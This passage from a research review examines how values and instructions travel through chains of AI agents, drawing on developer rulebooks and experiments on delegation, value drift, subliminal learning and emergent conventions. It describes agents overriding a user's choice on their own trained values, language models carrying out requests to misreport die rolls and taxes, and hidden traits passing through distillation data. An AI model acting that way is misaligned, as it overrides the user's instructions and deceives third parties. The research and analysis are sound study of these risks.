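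Developers' rules have no legal force over the customer or the supplier, but they may affect what the agents do, because companies train their models on them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a "chain of command" to resolve conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has a level of authority. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide, lists the levels in the December 2025 version in the order root, system, developer and user. OpenAI sets the root rules, which nobody else can override. In this list, "developer" means a company that builds a product on the model, such as the company behind the assistant.

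A model should follow every applicable instruction unless it conflicts with one of higher authority. Suppose the assistant's company permits payments of up to 1,000 euros. This doesn't conflict with the customer's limit of 200 euros, because an agent that asks her about any larger payment complies with both. If the company instead forbids the agent to interrupt customers about payments below 1,000 euros, the company's instruction outranks hers.

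Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, "operators", who build products on Claude, and users. If the office assistant ran on Claude, the company that built the assistant would be the operator and the customer would be the user. Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, but not on every point. For example, an operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests.

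### Approvals that arrive through another agent

Suppose the assistant tells the purchasing agent that the customer has approved the 900 euros. Under OpenAI's rules, much depends on how the message arrives. The first version of the *Model Spec*, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, treated instructions inside quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as information, not orders. Later versions keep this as the default, but an instruction with enough authority can change it.

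If the purchasing agent had called the assistant as a tool, the approval in the reply would be a claim to evaluate. If the assistant sent the same words as a user's message, they would seem to have a user's authority even though no user had written them. The purchasing agent could not tell from the ranking alone whether the customer had approved anything.

Under Anthropic's rules for Claude, another AI agent can be one of Claude's principals if it has the role of operator or user. But if an agent passes on an approval that it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the action, and check that report against other information if the action could have serious consequences. Authority to approve cannot grow as it passes down a chain, so an assistant that may approve payments of up to 200 euros could not authorise the purchasing agent to pay 900.

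This rule is sensible, but the purchasing agent needs something to check. If the agent can communicate only with the assistant, it may have to refuse the payment or wait.

### Whose value leads to a refusal

Suppose the purchasing agent refuses to buy from the cheapest supplier, a lawful business, because the supplier's parent company runs fur farms. The customer mentioned working conditions but never animals. Riedl and Desai describe a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer identical products, and the agent chooses the more expensive one because its seller has committed to ending animal cruelty. The preference comes from the agent's training, not from the user. Riedl and Desai's case is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

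Developers do, however, try to give their models values. Anthropic states in *Claude's new constitution* that it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". The constitution also allows Claude to decline tasks it considers sufficiently unethical, if it is open about declining. The refusal to deal with the fur company could therefore be what the developer intended and still not reflect any value the customer expressed.

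Such a document makes the developer a plausible source of the value but doesn't prove that it was the source. The assistant's company might have told the agent to avoid fur producers, or the assistant might have changed "good labour conditions" to "ethical suppliers" when passing on the request. The origin is even less clear if the agent rejects a supplier for mistreating its workers, because the customer's preference and the model's training both favour that choice. Rerunning the chain several times without the customer's preference could show whether the rejection depended on it.

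### Loyalty and disclosure

Riedl and Desai see a problem of loyalty in the phonograph purchase. A human agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not secretly pursue other interests. In another of their examples, an agent finds the same item for 425 and 450 dollars and picks the more expensive one because the agent's company has a deal with the seller. The purchase is within the user's 500-dollar budget, so she may never find out about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

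Riedl and Desai propose that developers train agents to be loyal to the user except where this would break the law. They also propose that agents have a duty to tell third parties that they are AIs and whom they represent. They give the example of bots that book restaurant tables to resell the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has no customer to hold responsible and no agent to sue. With disclosure, the restaurant could turn away resellers and still accept bookings for real guests.

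Loyalty to the user conflicts with the developers' rankings whenever a company's instructions work against the user's interests. Riedl and Desai cite a *Model Spec* example in which the model declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to talk about the company's similar products. That is reasonable for a shop's chatbot, but a shopping assistant that did this would be working against its user. Whether the ranking is acceptable therefore depends partly on whom the user believes the agent works for.

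The proposed duty of loyalty may be too strong if it obliges an agent to buy from any lawful supplier that suits its user. Human agents can refuse a task they find wrong, or resign, but they may not accept it and quietly serve another cause. A weaker rule for software would allow the purchasing agent to reject the fur company as long as it told the customer about the cheaper offer and its reason for rejecting it. She could then overrule the agent or use another one. This rule would extend disclosure to the principal, whereas Riedl and Desai mainly want it for third parties.

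### Whether agents follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. To measure how closely they follow it, OpenAI has written 596 test prompts, each a short conversation, covering 225 specific points. A model could pass all of these tests and still omit the customer's limit when it hands a long task to another agent.

Legal rules can't fill this gap, because they apply whether or not the agents obey their instructions. If the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake, the customer would probably have to honour the 900-euro order under articles 7 and 8, even if her agents had respected her limit in every earlier purchase.

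## Experiments with people who delegate choices to machines

Legal rules and developers' rules both start from what the principal told the agent to do. But people sometimes give vague instructions because they want something they would rather not ask for. Suppose the office customer tells her assistant to get the lowest price, and the purchasing agent gets a discount by telling a supplier that the office is a charity. She never asked for a lie, and she might be appalled or quietly pleased by it. Psychologists and economists study such situations by paying people to play simple games through a machine and comparing them with people who play for themselves.

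### Cheating on a die roll

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, grouped into four main studies. In the first two studies, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a 6 earned 60.

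In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program report for them, and each group instructed it differently:

- With explicit rules, participants stated which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- With example data, they chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program. The reports matched the rolls in one set, sometimes exceeded them in another, and were always 6 in the last.
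- With a broad goal, they set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The second study had 801 participants. Those in the three delegation groups could report the rolls themselves instead of delegating, and about half delegated, whichever method they had. The table leaves out those who reported the rolls themselves in these groups.

| Who reported the rolls | People in study 1 | People in study 2 | Share who were honest |
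|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 152 | 205 | 95% |
| A program with explicit rules | 142 | 104 | about 75% |
| A program with example data | 150 | 103 | about 50% |
| A program with a broad goal | 153 | 99 | about 15% |

Some participants who would have reported their own rolls truthfully were apparently willing to write a rule for lying. Köbis and colleagues had expected example data and broad goals to reduce honesty, but had not expected explicit rules to do so.

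Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. The dial also made it easy to cheat a little. If its positions were evenly spaced, moving it one step away from accuracy would have added only about four cents over ten rolls. Some of the drop in honesty may therefore come from the choices the dial offered. Still, anyone who wanted honest reports could have turned the dial all the way to accuracy, and in the second study they could have avoided the dial.

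### What the instruction leaves on record

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating. People don't like to see themselves as dishonest, and that is hard to avoid when writing "if the die shows 1, report 6". A dial lets them get the money without spelling out the lie. This is plausible, but the researchers also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers.

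The methods also differ in what an investigator could learn afterwards. A written rule shows both the lie and who asked for it. A choice of example data shows less, because the participant may only have glanced at the examples. Still, ignorance is a weak excuse, since a separate group mostly predicted correctly what a program trained on each set would do. A dial set to "maximize profit" shows that the participant wanted money, but it contains no request for false reports, so the participant's preference for profit over honesty takes effect without being stated.

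Such a case still leaves a record. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, and a stored dial setting is an example. But the setting would look the same whether the person wanted false reports or assumed that the program would earn as much as it honestly could. The customer's request for the lowest price is ambiguous in the same way.

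Ordinary language can be just as ambiguous. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human and for a chatbot. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

To find out what the writers had wanted, Köbis and colleagues asked them which numbers they expected the agent to report for ten particular rolls. By this measure, 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating. Independent raters who read the same instructions put the figure at 40%. Most of the gap came from partial cheating, which the raters saw in 25% of the instructions and the writers admitted to in 10%. Either the raters were too suspicious or some writers hid what they had wanted, but the instructions alone don't show which.

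An assistant could use the researchers' method by asking the customer, before it buys anything, whether it may claim a discount she isn't entitled to. Her answer would be a much better record of her values than "get the lowest price". Being asked might also change her instructions, since participants were far more honest when they had to spell out the reports than when they set a dial.

People can also delegate dishonesty without giving any instruction. In a supplementary experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A customer could similarly pick a purchasing agent for its record of low prices and never ask how it gets them. The provenance record would then show the choice of agent and an order that didn't ask for anything dishonest.

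### How people and language models responded to dishonest requests

Köbis and colleagues then recruited 975 people to carry out the written instructions and gave GPT-4 the same instructions. The people earned up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. Both the people and GPT-4 nearly always followed honest instructions, but they differed sharply when the writer wanted the highest possible reports.

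The fourth study repeated this with a tax game. Its 695 participants, after exclusions, earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Another 869 people and four language models acted as their agents. Across the two games, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. The models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

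People's instructions to machine and human agents differed much less than the agents' responses to them. In the die game, there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In the tax game, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average and human agents to declare 85.0%. Most of the difference in conduct therefore came from how readily the agents complied.

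The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so these rates may not hold for newer ones. The researchers also tested warnings in different places. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instruction. With every other warning, including a general reminder about fairness and integrity, three of the four models still mostly cheated in the die game. In a delegation chain, such a ban would have little effect unless the assistant passed it on to the purchasing agent.

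A person who refuses a dishonest request also helps with tracing, because the principal must then drop the request, find someone else or say more plainly what they want. If a dishonest request has to pass through three employees who each independently comply 40% of the time, it gets through about 6% of the time. With three machines that each independently comply 95% of the time, it gets through about 86% of the time. Nobody has measured these chains, and real agents might reword the request along the way, but the example shows how replacing people with machines could remove many of these refusals.

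### Delegation that made people more cooperative

Other experiments found that people behaved less selfishly when they acted through a machine. de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, studied people who programmed self-driving cars to act for them. The experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making*. The researchers had expected the volunteers to become more selfish, because earlier work had found that people did so when they acted through human intermediaries.

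The first experiment, as Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes it, had 96 Americans each play a prisoner's dilemma with three other people. In this game, each player gains by being selfish, but everyone does better if all cooperate. Participants cooperated more when they programmed their cars than when they made the choices directly. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* summarises the other four experiments:

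- Programming made selfish short-term rewards less important to participants, which increased cooperation.
- The effect persisted when participants could reprogram their cars during the game.
- Participants changed their programs in response to how the other players behaved.
- The effect also appeared in an abstract game without cars.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with a game in which six players try to avoid a shared loss. Each player starts with 40 units and gives 0, 2 or 4 to a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it. Some participants chose one of five ready-made agents to play for them, and others set an agent's behaviour themselves.

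| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Six ready-made agents chosen by participants | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Six agents set up by participants | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |

The evidence that delegation had an effect is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Across both delegation conditions, 20 of 23 groups reached the target, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people playing for themselves. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a difference at least this unlikely would occur about 20% of the time if delegation had no effect. The groups without agents also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people to delegate or play for themselves.

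*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version with 460 people in 115 groups of four. The target was 80, and groups that missed it had a 50% chance of losing what they had left. Each group played twice. Participants did not know in advance about the second game, but they could reprogram their agents before it began.

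People who delegated gave something in more of the rounds, but their groups weren't more successful. When players could give 0, 2 or 4, delegating groups gave about 92 units on average in the first game and just under 80 in the second, and their success rate did not differ significantly from that of the other groups. When players could also give 1 or 3, delegating groups did significantly worse than groups of people playing for themselves, 91% of which succeeded in both games. People who delegate can't step in to make up a small shortfall in the last round, as people playing for themselves can.

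An agent's settings also don't fully reveal its user's values. They determine exactly what the agent will do in each round, but an investigator who reads them may still not know whether the user cared about the group. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that about 41% of participants who set up their own agent made it "compensatory", so that it gave more when the others gave less. They say that two variants can also be considered cooperative, since these agents give something in most rounds. But they describe compensatory strategies in general as mostly selfish, because players who use them are happy to let others pay.

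### When a flawed delegate does better

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) argue in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* that a group can do better with badly chosen agents than with people who make mistakes as they play. Their evidence comes from an evolutionary model, not an experiment with people. The model simulates 100 players with five possible strategies, and successful strategies spread as players copy them. Players without an agent can make a mistake in any round, while those with one can make a mistake only beforehand, by choosing the wrong agent or entering a wrong setting, after which the agent plays without error.

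With the 90% risk of loss, players who chose ready-made agents succeeded more often than players without agents as long as the error rate was below about 45%. For players who programmed their own agents, the limit was about 16%. One reason is that people who choose an agent have fewer chances to make a mistake. At an error rate of 10%, someone who acts directly has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten rounds, but someone who chooses an agent has only a 10% chance of choosing the wrong one. Even the wrong agent may do no harm. If everyone else gives 2 in every round, an agent that copies the others behaves like one that always gives 2.

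The model assumes that people make mistakes at a fixed rate and that the agents never do, so it can't establish that real people are better off delegating. The 2025 experiment found that they often were not. But the model does show that a group can succeed even when some of its agents follow strategies their principals never intended, so a good result is weak evidence that an agent has preserved its principal's values.

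### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is when people choose. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), an earlier version of the 2022 study, suggests that deciding in advance makes participants think about what they want instead of reacting emotionally to other players. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by de Melo's team, in which people who stated in advance what they would do in each situation acted as fairly as people who programmed an agent. This suggests that planning ahead, not the machine, produced the fairness. The die game, by contrast, has no other player to react to, so planning ahead removes no anger or fear of betrayal.

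The stakes also differed. In the die game, lying always earns the player more money, which comes only from the research budget. In the game with a 90% risk, a player who gives a fair share of 20 units keeps the other 20 if the group succeeds. A player who gives nothing to a group that fails keeps 40 units only 10% of the time, or 4 on average. Cooperation in that game can therefore come from good planning as much as from concern for others. The 2025 experiment used a 50% risk, at which both choices are worth 20 on average. This makes it a better test of whether people want to cooperate.

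People can also act differently when they know that someone else will gain or lose. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that their 1,198 participants were substantially more generous to a machine partner when they knew that a person would receive its earnings. A customer whose agents deal only with other agents might likewise forget that a shop owner bears the loss. This is a guess from a different situation, but an assistant could easily test it by naming the people affected.

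The interface explains some of the remaining difference. People who set up an agent for the collective-risk game had to specify what it would do when others gave more or less than a chosen amount, much as people wrote explicit rules in the die game. They couldn't just tell the agent to maximise profit. Yet even writing explicit rules made people less honest than reporting for themselves did, so a precise interface can't by itself explain why delegation sometimes improves conduct.

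RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes the first findings of a project by Terrucha and Köbis, designed for 3,200 participants, four games and several kinds of agent. Delegation made people more generous when they alone decided how to divide money with someone else. It reduced cooperation in the other three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, where de Melo and colleagues had found the opposite. These early results come from a conference talk and deserve less weight than the finished studies, but they are evidence against the idea that delegating in advance generally makes people more cooperative.

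### From one handoff to a chain

In all of these experiments, the machine carried out the task itself instead of passing it on. The results therefore show how an interface changes what a person asks for, but not what happens to the request after several handoffs. Random assignment makes the die-roll evidence for the interface's effect fairly strong. A participant who sets a dial also knows which program will act on it, while the office customer may not know that the purchasing agent exists.

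Although the payments were small, behavior in the experiments may still reflect behavior elsewhere. Köbis and colleagues cite research in which people who cheated in die-roll games were also more likely to dodge fares on public transport. But no participant risked a lawsuit or the loss of a supplier, and larger sums could make people more careful or more tempted. The participants may also differ from people who use agents by choice. In both studies with written instructions, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

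A game that lasts a few minutes also can't show what people learn over months of use. RC Trust reports that participants were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money. If customers behave the same way, they may keep an assistant that gets low prices by lying, without finding out about the lies. An experiment could test this by having people use the same assistant for several weeks, with either one or five agents behind it. Researchers could ask participants at the start which methods they would accept, then check later whether the agents had kept to those methods and whether participants had looked at what the agents did.

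## Experiments on how values spread between language-model agents

The experiments with people stop when the first agent acts. To study what happens next, researchers give one agent a value, let it exchange messages with others, and measure whether the others' answers change. Suppose the office customer's assistant has a strong concern for the company's public image, which the customer never expressed, and tells the search agent to favour well-known brands. We would want to know whether the purchasing agent acts on that concern, and whether anyone looking at the order could tell that the concern came from the assistant.

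### How ValueFlow measures a value

*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) represents a group of agents as a graph. Each node is one call to a language model, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first call's answer is part of the second call's input. An agent that answers in three rounds appears as three nodes, so the arrows never form a loop.

To measure values, the researchers took the 56 items of the Schwartz Value Survey, such as equality, national security and detachment from worldly concerns, and had language models write ten yes-or-no questions for each. One question about equality is "Should everyone have the same opportunities in society?" A yes supports the value in seven of the ten questions and rejects it in the other three. The agents answer in up to 50 words. Another language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 10 by how far it leans towards yes, and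 a program reverses the scores for the three negative questions. An agent's score for a value is the average over the ten questions.

Liu and colleagues checked both the questions and the judge. People who read a sample of 168 questions agreed with the intended direction in about 87% of cases, so a few questions may measure something else. Two people also scored 224 answers, and the judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.8 points on average. That difference is small compared with the shifts in the experiments, which often exceeded five points.

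To inject a value, the researchers add agents instructed to strongly endorse or reject it, and include their answers among those that the target agent reads. The added agents always push against the target's own tendency, towards 10 if the target scores below 6 without interference and towards 0 otherwise.

### How far one agent follows the others

In the basic experiment, a single agent reads five answers before giving its own. The researchers vary how strongly those answers favour the value and record their average score $x$ and the agent's own score $y$. They then fit a straight line:

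$$y = bx + c$$

The slope $b$ is the agent's susceptibility. With a slope of 0.5, raising the average of the five answers by four points raises the agent's score by two. The constant $c$ reflects the part of the agent's score that doesn't depend on the others' answers. The line fits fairly well for most values, and worst where the slope is close to zero.

| Model | Mean slope over 56 values |
|---|---|
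| Gemma3-27B | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.32 |

The slope varies more between values than between models. In Qwen3-8B, it was 1.05 for preserving one's public image and 0.99 for detachment, so the agent's own answers shifted about as far as the answers it read. The values that Schwartz groups under universalism, which include social justice and equality, had a mean slope of 0.42. With a new set of questions, the ranking of the 56 values correlated at 0.60 with the original ranking, so the rank of any single value is only approximate.

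Liu and colleagues describe values with low slopes as resistant to drift, but whether that resistance is desirable depends on whose value it is. The office customer's concern for working conditions falls under universalism. If the purchasing agent already shares it, a low slope protects that concern from an agent that argues for the cheapest supplier. But if the customer cares much more about workers than the model does by default, the purchasing agent would take on less than half of the difference because of the same low slope. With a slope of zero, neither intruders nor the customer would influence the agent's value.

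Part of the shift may come from the extra agents' confident tone rather than the values they promote. In a control experiment covering ten of the values, the extra agents spoke with great confidence but promoted no particular value. The target's score then varied over a range of 1.9 points, compared with 6.1 when the extra agents did promote one. Liu and colleagues conclude that about 68% of the shift comes from the content of the answers. That figure assumes that the effects of tone and content add up, but the experiment does suggest that a confident tone alone can move an agent.

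Telling the agent to give weight to others' views generally raised the slope, though by very different amounts for different values. The agent also moved further when the five answers came from agents with varied backgrounds than when the answers were nearly identical, even though the average score was about the same.

These models date from 2023 to 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones, so the slopes may not hold for agents in use today. The judge scored only the agents' answers, not their actions, and an agent can say that fair wages matter but still order from the supplier that pays the worst wages.

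### Which positions spread a value furthest

For whole networks, Liu and colleagues measure how much the final answers move for each point of change at the source. They call this system susceptibility:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|y_i'-y_i|}{\Delta}$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents that give the final answers, $y_i$ and $y_i'$ are the scores of agent $i$ without and with the injected value, and $\Delta$ is the size of the intended change at the source. Suppose an agent that normally scores 4 is pushed towards 10, so $\Delta=6$. If the two final answers move by 0.3 and 1.5 points, their shares of the intended change are 0.05 and 0.25, and the system susceptibility is 0.15.

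The average can hide a large local effect. Across 60 combinations of value, network and position, the mean system susceptibility was 0.10, but the most affected final answer moved twice as far on average. In a quarter of the combinations, that answer moved by more than 0.3 points per point of change. The formula also ignores the direction of a shift, so it counts an agent that reacts against the injected value the same as one that adopts it. A high figure therefore shows that the final answer depends on the source, but doesn't show that the value reached it.

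Liu and colleagues tried chains, trees, stars, meshes and layered networks of agents, all running Qwen3-8B. An injected value had the most effect when it started in a central agent, whose answers reach more of the final agents. It had less effect if the agent it started in also read many unaffected answers, which diluted its influence. In the office example, the assistant is central, since the search and purchasing agents both work from its messages. A concern for public image would therefore probably spread further from the assistant than from the purchasing agent.

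The layout and the slopes are not enough to predict the result. The researchers tested a simple formula that multiplies an agent's slope by the share of final agents it can reach, then divides by one plus the number of answers the agent reads. The formula explained only 12% of the variation, and in star networks its predictions pointed slightly in the wrong direction. The researchers take the unexplained variation as a sign that interaction between language models has its own effect. They may be right, but a better formula might explain more, because this one applies the slope only once, however many handoffs separate the source from the final answer.

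### Does a value fade along a chain?

If each agent in a chain read only the answer before it, and all had the same slope and constant, we could calculate how quickly an injected value would fade. Take two runs whose first answers differ by $d$ points. The constant $c$ is the same in both and cancels out, so the next answers differ by $bd$, the ones after that by $b^2d$, and after $k$ steps the difference is

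$$b^k d$$

With Qwen3-8B's mean slope of 0.56, about 18% of the original difference remains after three steps, compared with 94% for a slope of 0.98. Liu and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in an experiment with layers of five agents, where they injected values with slopes of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28 into the first layer. The value with the highest slope persisted through the later layers, while the one with the lowest soon faded.

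The researchers also tested a more realistic task, in which three agents write an opinion piece. A planner produces an outline, a drafter turns it into about 250 words, and a reviser polishes the text without adding new claims. In half of the 36 runs, the researchers told the planner to let a certain value shape its arguments and told the other two agents nothing about it. A judge from a different model family rated how strongly each text endorsed the value, from 1 to 7.

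| Value and instruction | Outline | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment, no instruction | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Detachment, given to the planner | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.89 |
| National security, no instruction | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| National security, given to the planner | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

The largest loss was 0.11 points. The decay formula predicts a loss of about this size for detachment, which has a slope of 0.99. After two handoffs, the text should keep 98% of its four-point lead over the uninstructed version and score 6.92. The formula does not fit the result for national security, which has a slope of 0.81. Only about two points of its three-point lead should have survived, for a final score of about 6.0 instead of 7.0.

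The difference probably comes from the agents' roles. In the slope experiment, each agent answers the question itself and can weigh the other answers against its own view. The drafter, however, has to write the piece that the outline describes, and the reviser may not add claims, so both can pass on a value without being persuaded of it. A slope measured among peers is therefore weak evidence about an agent that follows a brief.

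The rating scale could also hide a loss, because the outlines already scored the maximum of 7. If an outline endorsed a value far more strongly than a 7 requires, the final text could be noticeably weaker and still score 7. The researchers also chose two values with high slopes, so the pipeline does not show whether a value with a low slope would survive as well.

The office assistant's message to the purchasing agent is more like an outline than a colleague's opinion. If the message favors famous brands, that preference could carry over to the order almost unchanged, even though the purchasing agent would have had no such preference of its own. But acting on a value in an order may mean paying a higher price, whereas a writer gives up nothing by expressing one in an essay. An explicit prohibition is an even harder case, because it has to stop an agent from doing something.

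### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Readers could trace the idea of detachment to the planner's outline. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from text that shows no sign of it, which they called "subliminal learning". It happens when developers train one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher, a common way to make smaller or cheaper models.

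The experiment was repeated by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. It has four steps:

1. Tell the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as pandas.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any reply that contains something else.
3. Train the student, which starts as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these replies.
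4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a student that learned from a teacher without the instruction.

The students often came to share the teacher's preference, and the effect was stronger for politicians than for animals. One Qwen2.5-7B student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its replies, compared with 0.06% for its counterpart. Yet the preference was barely detectable in the numbers. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to separate a teacher's number lists from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53 on a measure where guessing gives 0.50.

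The data must contain some signal, or the student could not learn from it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work located this signal at the points in the text where teacher and student would have predicted different continuations. Ignoring those points during training removed the effect. The signal therefore consists of slight differences in which digits come next, and a human reader would not see anything about pandas in them.

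The effect is not universal. Some of the students in the reproduction became less likely to name the teacher's favourite, and a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no transfer. Nief and colleagues tested LoRA, a common low-compute method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. Transfer was strongest when this addition was of medium size, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its replies when it had the same system prompt as in training and in 13% without one, compared with 9% before training.

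Calling the effect an artefact of LoRA may go too far. Many developers use LoRA, so even an artefact of it can end up in real products. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in models they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight of its new training tasks, though some traits transferred much more than others. When the task was to summarise texts, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

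It is less clear what happens between unrelated models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that its teachers and students all started from the same model, whereas developers often train one model on a different model's output.

Values could spread this way when the company behind the purchasing agent trains it on another model's output, but not during a single purchase, because the office agents exchange messages without retraining one another. After such training, the agent might have a preference that nobody at the company chose and that nobody could find by reading the training data. A provenance record that starts with the customer's request would miss the source of that preference, so an investigator would also need to know which model produced the data and what instructions it had at the time.

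### Conventions that no agent started with

*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* suggests that values can arise from interaction between agents. The best evidence for something similar comes from agents choosing letters, a much simpler matter. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five turns and is not told that a larger group exists.

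Every group settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds. Some letters won more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference on their first turn. Flint Ashery and colleagues followed how this happened in Llama-3.1-70B, with a choice between Q and M:

- On the first turn, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance.
- On the second, they nearly always repeated a letter that had worked and switched after a failure. Overall, they chose M 48.7% of the time.
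- On the third, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

Much of the shift on the third turn came from agents that had failed twice. Those that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This made M slightly more common and therefore more likely to match, so more agents adopted it.

The bias towards M arises because the model reacts differently to the same failures depending on the letters. Agents with empty memories look neutral because nothing has yet triggered this difference, so no agent favoured M at the start. Testing one agent with the right memory could reveal the difference, but a designer who only tests each agent once before release could miss it.

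Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might recognise a coordination game from their training data and reproduce the known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models, when asked, believed they were playing against a single opponent. The obvious strategy for two players is to stick to the first letter that works, which would have made agreement across the group harder. A few agents that always played another letter could also overturn an established convention, which would not happen if the models were reproducing a known outcome. In one group of 48 agents, a single such agent was enough, while another model required two-thirds of the group. The reply is convincing about how agreement arises, but training may still explain why the model treats Q and M differently.

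The same effect occurs with more sensitive words. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested four models on eleven pairs of words and found that groups could strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create one where there was none. For example, Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay" when alone, but towards "gay" in groups of six or more. The preferences of single agents can therefore be a poor guide to what a group of them will do. The words were only labels for scoring points, so the Llama result is not evidence of the agents' views on sexuality.

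### When a group keeps an opinion it was pushed into

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, come closer to values by letting agents choose between opinions. One of 50 agents at a time hears what all the others think and states its own opinion, with no memory of earlier rounds. If $m$ is the share of the group that supports opinion A minus the share that supports B, the probability that the agent chooses A is roughly

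$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and $h$ is its own bias towards A. If $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.1, the agent chooses A about 60% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only about 6% of the time when 45 of the 50 agents support B. A group that starts with such a majority for B can therefore keep it for a long time, even though every agent is biased towards A.

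The researchers fitted this formula to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. In Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck in this way, compared with 30% in the version of ChatGPT they tested. They also took a group of 50 agents, added 35 that never changed their minds, and later removed those 35. On whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, the group switched sides and did not switch back. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, where the model's own bias was stronger, the group returned to its original view even after exposure to 225 such agents.

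This is a serious problem for tracing, because two groups with the same model, instructions and members can hold opposite opinions as a result of agents that have since left. Interviewing the remaining agents would not help, because none of them has any memory of what happened. An investigator could identify the agents that caused the switch only from a stored log of earlier messages. The problem is more relevant to large groups of agents that see one another's opinions than to the office customer's three agents, which mostly pass work in one direction.

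### Finding the source of an unknown value

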